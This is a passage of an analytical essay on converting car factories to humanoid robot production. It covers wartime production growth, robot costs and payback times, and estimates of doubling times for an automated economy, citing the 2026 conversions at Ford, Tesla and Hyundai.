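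Car makers were used to long runs of an unchanged design, but combat units kept asking for changes to their aircraft. Putting each change into production would have slowed the assembly lines, so the Army Air Forces let factories continue building standard models and sent many of the finished planes to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Robot makers could similarly build a standard body and fit better hands or computers afterwards, but rebuilding finished robots would add to their cost.

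Wartime production is also a direct check on the tonnage conversion. American carmakers built about 4.8 million cars and trucks in 1941, weighing very roughly 7 million tonnes in total. The country's entire output of airframes in 1944, including spare parts, weighed 0.5 million tonnes, or 7% as much. Carmakers were also building trucks, tanks and guns, so their own output did not shrink to 7%. Even so, Todd's 50% looks high for a light machine with many small parts.

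At its peak, Willow Run made about 24 kg of bomber per square foot per year, a sixth of the 150 kg of car that a modern plant makes. If converted car plants made robots at Willow Run's rate per square foot, they could produce about 270 million a year. The comparison is rough because bombers are large and hollow, but the result is close to the estimate of 240 million based on manufacturing cost.

### How fast wartime production grew

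Denain and Rivière compare how quickly output grew before and after several sudden increases in demand. A figure of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
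| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

*The Production Record* supports the figure for aircraft. The weight of American planes built each year rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, or 2.6-fold a year.

If robot production started at one million a year and grew as fast as American fighter production, it would take almost seven years to reach a billion a year. At the growth rate of American tank production, it would take more than four and a half years. Todd's estimate of under five years would therefore require growth at the wartime tank rate throughout, starting from one million robots a year, a level the world's robot makers have not yet reached.

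### Forecasts for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's scenario for 2030 assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. It assumes that demand is then practically unlimited and money is no constraint. In the scenario, ordinary human engineers and managers still run the factories, and robots do not yet help build other robots.

The forecast uses two methods. The first assumes that humanoid makers are already producing 200,000 a year when demand jumps, with output doubling every nine months (a factor of 2.5 a year). In the wartime cases it treats as most comparable, growth after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times the earlier rate. Applying these multiples to humanoids gives growth by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 a year and output of roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The top of this range is doubtful because it requires faster growth than any case in the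 table, including synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing.

The second forecast, based on factories and parts, is lower. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed. Denain and Rivière consider an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. A rate above 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

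Reducers account for most of that range. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible if demand jumped, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, which would cut the number of robots to a third.

Factory space would be much less of a problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas but an eighth of the space that carmakers already have. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

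Converting old plants would save time mainly in Western countries, where a new factory takes two years or more. Chinese builders can finish one in 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months, so in China a conversion would save little or no time.

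### Conversions under way in 2026

Ford's Louisville plant in Kentucky shows that 6 to 10 months is optimistic even when the new product is another vehicle. Denain and Rivière use the plant as their example and estimate that its conversion from petrol to electric vehicles takes 8 to 10 months. But Ford built its last petrol cars there in December 2025, and in September 2026 *Where Will The Ford Fathom Be Built?* (Menon, 2026) still gave 2027 as the start of production for the new electric truck. The plant will therefore go at least a year without producing vehicles for sale.

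To convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, Ford removed 25,000 tons of equipment and poured concrete across 230,000 square feet, according to Goodlede's *Kentucky factory that built gas cars for 70 years is now EV-only*. In August Ford announced that the retooling was complete, then corrected itself and said it was still under way. Compton (2026), in *Inside Ford's $2B overhaul of its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant*, puts the investment at $2 billion, or about $670 per square foot. Refitting all 900 million square feet of the world's car plants at that price would cost $600 billion, about 30% of carmakers' annual revenue.

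Tesla's Fremont plant in California is the closest thing to a real test of the tonnage conversion, because Tesla replaced a car line there with one for its Optimus humanoid. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026. Workers then stripped it in 46 days, removing the conveyors and robot arms and breaking up the concrete pits, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026).

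Tesla reused little of the old machinery. *马斯克发布大合照* (Cailian Press, 2026) reports that the new equipment includes production lines bought from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. Tesla kept the building and many of the people. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company moved workers and engineers from the old line to the robot program, along with dozens from the Model Y. Much the same mix carried over from cars to aircraft in the 1940s.

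Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in August, about ten times as many as in the spring, and managers wanted to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Most of the robots go to testing, training and data collection, and Tesla does not plan to sell this version. Lambert also describes misaligned parts on the line and suppliers that cannot maintain quality at higher volumes.

Musk expects output to depend on the slowest supplier of any of the robot's roughly 10,000 parts (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). Tesla's October report to shareholders left Optimus's production capacity blank. At the company's annual meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). His earlier dates for Optimus have slipped, but if this one holds, Tesla will have taken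 about a year and a half to go from the last car to large-scale production of robots.

Tesla's plans are also a check on the floor-space estimate. The company used to list the capacity of the Model S and X line as 100,000 cars a year, and it has designed the new line for a target of a million robots a year. That is ten robots for each car, which is close to Todd's ratio of 9.4 and far above the 0.9 that floor space implies. So far, Tesla has only shown that it can make several hundred robots a week. Even 500 a week would be 26,000 a year, or about one robot for every four cars the old line could build. The old line also had a fairly low output for its size, so the ratio at a busier car plant would probably be lower.

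Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas humanoid, is planning on a much smaller scale. It wants to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, according to 최 (2026), in *'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화*. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) describes a plant that Hyundai still has to build, so it may not be a converted car plant. At about 90 kg each, 30,000 Atlases would weigh as much as 1,800 cars, while Hyundai and its sister company Kia sell around seven million cars a year.

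Hyundai intends to use 25,000 of the robots in its own and Kia's plants. They will start in 2028 by sorting parts into the order in which workers need them, and begin assembling parts in 2030. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that Hyundai has set up an office to buy robot parts in bulk, and that its training centre for Atlas in Georgia is now fully open after a pilot that began in June. So a company that knows both cars and humanoids well is planning to add robots to its car business, and shows no sign of wanting to replace that business with a robot business.

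### Could AI make the conversion much faster?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, guesses that a superintelligence could raise production to a billion robots a year in about a year. Todd's guess is more cautious, at 2 to 8 years. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires 17 doublings, which would take 17 years if production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many of its early years. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than this historical pace.

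The best reason to expect a large speed-up is that AI could supply the management and engineering expertise that wartime aircraft makers lacked most. It could plan the conversion of thousands of plants at once and redesign the robot whenever a part ran short, for example by replacing dexterous hands with grippers.

A superintelligence would still need machines to make the gears. A billion robots with 22 reducers each would require about 1,300 times today's output, and so a great many new cutting and grinding machines. American machine-tool makers increased their sales about sixfold between 1939 and 1942. A superintelligence might find a quicker way to make precise gears, such as pressing them from metal powder, but it would have to perfect the process and build the equipment within the same year. Kokotajlo's guess isn't physically impossible, but if production starts at about a million robots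 a year, it would require growth hundreds of times faster than in any of the wartime cases.

Estimates that assume full conversion may be too high, because people will still want cars. The American government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, but no government is likely to do that for robots in peacetime, so robot makers would have to outbid car buyers for the plants. This would be easy if a plant could make nine robots in place of each car, because nine robots at $20,000 each would bring in $180,000, compared with about $22,000 for the average vehicle. If it could make only 0.9 robots per car, the revenue would be about $18,000, and carmakers would have no reason to switch until robots sold for more. Robots probably would sell for more at first, because those that could do a worker's job would be scarce and very valuable.

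Carmakers could also start with plants they don't need. China's car industry could build well over 10 million more vehicles a year than it does now. At 0.9 robots per car, that spare capacity alone could produce at least 9 million humanoids a year without reducing the supply of cars. That is close to the top of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030.

Lithium for batteries is another possible limit. A billion robots with 2 kWh batteries would need 2 billion kWh of cells, which equals a year of world production by Denain and Rivière's count. At about 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, those cells would use 200,000 tonnes, or very roughly two-thirds of the lithium mined worldwide each year. If each robot needed three packs to swap during the day, a billion robots would need twice the lithium mined each year.

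An electric car with a 70 kWh battery uses as much lithium as 35 robots, so a factory that stopped making electric cars and built nine robots in place of each one would need less lithium than before. A lithium shortage would therefore appear mainly if people kept buying electric cars while other plants switched to robots. In that case, robot makers could use sodium batteries, which need no lithium but are heavier for the same energy. At 10 million robots a year, lithium supply would hardly matter, because the robots' batteries would take only 1% of the cells the world already makes.

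## Using the cost figure in estimates of industrial growth

The car benchmark suggests that an 80 kg robot would cost $1,600 to make, while the top of the corrected range is $13,700. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one would change the estimated doubling time of a fully automated economy by only about two weeks. However, the difference could affect whether households, or factories in poor countries, buy robots.

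### How quickly a robot pays for itself

A robot's payback time is its cost divided by the value of the work it does in a year. Forethought starts with an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs day and night works three times as many hours, and under expert AI direction it might do twice as much per hour, so its work could be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

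*The AI Industrial Explosion* arrives at a similar value from different assumptions. Binder assumes only average productivity but a higher wage of $30 an hour, which comes to about $260,000 over all 8,760 hours of the year. His robot costs $30,000, so it pays for itself in six weeks. This would take three days at a cost of $2,000 and about 14 months at $300,000.

Binder calls his figure conservative because employers also pay for benefits, breaks and management. But no robot works all 8,760 hours in a year, since it has to charge, cool down and have worn parts replaced. If it worked 60% of the time at half a person's speed, its work would be worth $79,000 a year, and the $30,000 robot would pay for itself in four and a half months. Today's wages are also high because workers are scarce, so an hour of work will be worth less once hundreds of millions of robots are competing to do it.

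### What a robot costs per hour

Todd calculates an hourly cost instead. A $10,000 robot that runs around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, and a $2,000 robot about $0.08. He adds 33% of the purchase cost each year for maintenance, which roughly doubles these figures, and $0.03 an hour for electricity.

The maintenance figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Todd compares it with maintenance on a car, which he says could easily cost 10% of the car's price each year. One of his readers objected that the average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, while a car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time and might go through two engines and three gearboxes. That is 22 times as much use, so maintenance would cost 220% of the purchase price each year.

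| Cost of robot | Per hour, 33% maintenance | Per hour, 220% maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0.18 | $0.61 |
| $7,400 | $0.59 | $2.17 |
| $10,000 | $0.79 | $2.92 |
| $30,000 | $2.30 | $8.71 |
| $100,000 | $7.60 | $29 |
| $300,000 | $23 | $87 |

The last column is probably too high, because an owner wouldn't spend $22,000 a year repairing a robot that costs $10,000 to replace. If the robot lasted about 5,000 hours, as a car does, replacing it would cost $2 per hour of work. Car repair bills also include mechanics' wages, and robots could eventually do that work. Even so, with heavy maintenance a $100,000 robot costs about as much as a $30-an-hour worker, while a $7,400 robot is still far cheaper.

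These figures leave out the cost of running the AI. Todd thought this might start as high as $10 an hour, but he expected efficiency to triple every year, which would bring it below two cents an hour after six years.

Binder's figures imply that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $0.67 an hour. He uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that this takes about 10^15 operations a second, and a server that can do 30 times as many rents for about $20 an hour. The computing would cost more than twice as much as buying a $7,400 robot body, which comes to $0.28 an hour. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the cost of the AI is much less certain than the cost of the robot.

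### Why payback time is not doubling time

In his interview with Patel, Shulman warned against treating a robot's payback time as the time needed to double the number of robots. Payback time describes a financial return at today's prices, in an economy that already has factories. To double the whole system, the robots also have to build a second set of factories, so the number of robots would not necessarily double every six weeks even if each robot earned its own cost in that time.

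Suppose a $100 million factory makes 10,000 robots a year for ten years. The factory costs $1,000 per robot. If the owner wants to double everything in one year, however, the full $100 million has to be spread over the first 10,000 robots, which raises the cost to $10,000 per robot. The factory will still be useful after that, but the robots it makes then come too late for this doubling.

Forethought expresses this as a multiplier, the number of years over which companies now spread the cost of a factory divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year spread, the doubling time T is the solution of:

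V × T = M + F × (10 ÷ T)

V is the yearly value of a robot's work, for which the table uses Binder's $260,000. F is the part of the robot's cost that pays for factories and machines, and M is the rest. Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so half of the robot's cost is a reasonable guess for F.

| Cost of robot | Payback time | Doubling time including factories |
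|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3 days | 2.4 months |
| $7,400 | 10 days | 4.6 months |
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| $100,000 | 5 months | 18 months |
| $300,000 | 14 months | 32 months |

Between the first and last rows, the robot's cost and payback time both rise about 150-fold, but the doubling time rises only 14-fold. When growth is slower, each factory has longer to pay for itself, which offsets much of the increase in cost.

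The shortest doubling times in the table aren't realistic because they would require companies to finish new factories within weeks, and even the fastest builders need about six months. For very cheap robots, construction time would limit growth long before their cost did.

Forethought's own estimate for the $100,000 robot is one to two years at this stage. Subtracting the wages of the engineers and managers whom AI would replace, which could halve the cost of a robot, brings the estimate down to about a year or less. But Forethought gives more weight to a method that doesn't use the price of a robot. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought's page prints both figures in billions), so they could reproduce their capital in roughly two years if they made nothing else.

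Shulman relies more heavily on cheap robots. He accepts that doubling in a year would raise the capital cost about tenfold, but expects his tenfold saving on each robot to cancel this out, which is how he gets a doubling time of less than a year. The middle estimate of $7,400 is about a seventh of the $50,000 he starts from, so it would still provide most of the saving he needs.

Companies could also avoid some of the tenfold increase by building cheaper factories that wear out sooner, which the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers as one way to grow faster. For someone who needs the output this year, a factory that costs 40% as much but lasts only three years is a good investment, even though it is a bad one over a decade.

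### Binder's model of a whole economy

A robot also needs steel, electricity and machine tools to work with, so the industries that supply them have to grow as well. 80,000 Hours writes in the introduction to its Shulman interview that growth would depend on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its components. Binder estimates this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. His main version covers 398 American industries.

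For each industry, the model tracks the materials and services it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast they wear out. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then:

output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital = g × capital

Binder solves this for all the industries at once, which gives the fastest growth rate they can sustain together. For example, suppose a made-up economy has one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up $0.50 of inputs, wears out $0.05 of capital, and requires $0.75 of buildings and machines. The remaining $0.45 can go into new capital, so the economy grows at 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year. Its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years.

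The model includes robots as extra capital. Binder's $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers at $70,000 each, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages requires about $0.10 of robots. If physical labour makes up $0.20 of each dollar of output, then each dollar of output requires $0.02 of robots in addition to $0.75 of other capital. That would lower the growth rate only from 0.60 to 0.58. If robots cost ten times as much, they would add $0.20 of capital per dollar of output, and the growth rate would fall to 0.47.

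The full model also includes the computers that run the AI, and the table shows its doubling times in years. In the last column, both robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the central case.

| How hard the factories work | Free labour | $30,000 robot | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Day and night, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

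At current hours, going from a $30,000 robot to completely free labour saves only about five weeks per doubling. The whole disagreement between the car benchmark and the corrected estimates is about robots that cost less than $30,000, so it takes place inside those five weeks. Binder's results lie close to a straight line:

doubling time ≈ 1.1 years + 0.1 year × (cost of robot ÷ $30,000)

The line assumes that computing costs are proportional to the robot's cost. On this line, the doubling time is about two weeks longer for a $13,700 robot than for a $1,600 one, and almost a year and a half for a $100,000 robot.

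In his August article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips "would not impact the growth rate significantly". His own table shows the growth rate falling by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.33 a year. Both rates are far above that of today's economy, which takes decades to double, but the difference between them compounds. After ten years, an economy would be about 270 times its original size at the higher rate and about 27 times at the lower. Binder's statement is fair if robots cost two or three times what he expects, but too strong if they cost $300,000.

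The same model explains why Forethought and Binder disagree about cheaper robots. Forethought claims that making robots twice as easy to produce doubles the growth rate, but this claim covers every kind of physical machine, so it holds only if factories, mines and power stations become easier to build too. If the cost of robots and computing alone halved, Binder's growth rate would rise by about 4%.

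Other assumptions affect the estimated growth rate more than the cost of a robot does. With factories running day and night, including the cost of robots and computing lowers the rate from 0.85 to 0.79. Assuming more expensive mining and energy lowers it further to 0.70, and construction delays lower it to 0.59. Letting people consume a plausible share of the output then cuts it to 0.32.

The cost of replacing workers also makes little difference during the transition from today's economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy, because they are slow to expand and everything needs them. Their output takes 4.1 years to double with free labour and 4.3 years with a $30,000 robot. Running factories day and night shortens this to 2.4 years.

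The model treats robot manufacturing as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumes that a dollar of robots needs as much factory capacity as a dollar of cars. It would miss a shortage of precision gears because they are a small part of the machinery industry. Commenting on the series as djbinder, Binder concedes that his method could miss a semiconductor shortage for the same reason, although he doubts there would be one. He adds that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects such costs to fall quickly.

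Binder also holds production methods fixed, apart from replacing the workers. The third part of his series considers methods that use more labour and less specialised machinery, which make sense when labour is nearly free. An economy that used these methods would contain more robots per dollar of output, so the cost of robots would matter somewhat more than it does in the table.

### Which jobs robots take first

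The cost can matter a great deal to an individual buyer, who cares about one robot in one job. The table gives payback times for four jobs. The third uses Shulman's figure of roughly $10,000 a year for the world's average income, and the fourth assumes one hour of housework a day, valued at $15. The payback times leave out maintenance, computing and the seller's profit.

| Job | Value per year | $1,600 robot | $7,400 robot | $30,000 robot |
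|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich-country factory, day and night | $260,000 | 2 days | 10 days | 6 weeks |
| Rich-country factory, one shift | $60,000 | 10 days | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| One shift at the world's average income | $10,000 | 2 months | 9 months | 3 years |
| Housework, one hour a day | $5,500 | 3.5 months | 16 months | 5.5 years |

A factory that runs day and night in a rich country would buy the robot at any of these costs. Few households would wait five and a half years to recover $30,000, but many might accept 16 months. If the car benchmark were right, robots would be worth buying for almost any physical job they could do, including jobs in poor countries. At $30,000, they would spread first to well-paid work with long hours.

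This order fits an assumption in Jones and Tonetti's growth model, in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that newly automated tasks are on average those with the highest labour costs. But a robot also has to be able to do the job, and some work, such as repairing old buildings, is expensive partly because every case is different.

The first useful robots will probably also be slow and unreliable, which makes their cost more important. If a robot works at a third of a person's speed for 60% of the time, its work is worth about $53,000 a year at $30 an hour. A $7,400 robot would pay for itself in seven weeks. A $100,000 robot would take almost two years before maintenance, or about five years with Todd's 33% for maintenance, and by then it would have worn out. Cheap robots could therefore be worth buying earlier, while the software is still poor, and those early sales would move manufacturers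 along the learning curve.

At first, the supply of precision gears may limit sales more than demand does. Denain and Rivière estimate that there are enough gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. While that limit lasts, makers could sell every robot to the best-paying customers, and a lower manufacturing cost would raise their profits before it raised their sales. Selling 500,000 robots at $50,000 each would leave them about $21 billion to spend on new plants and suppliers if each robot cost $7,400 to make, but only $10 billion if it cost $30,000.
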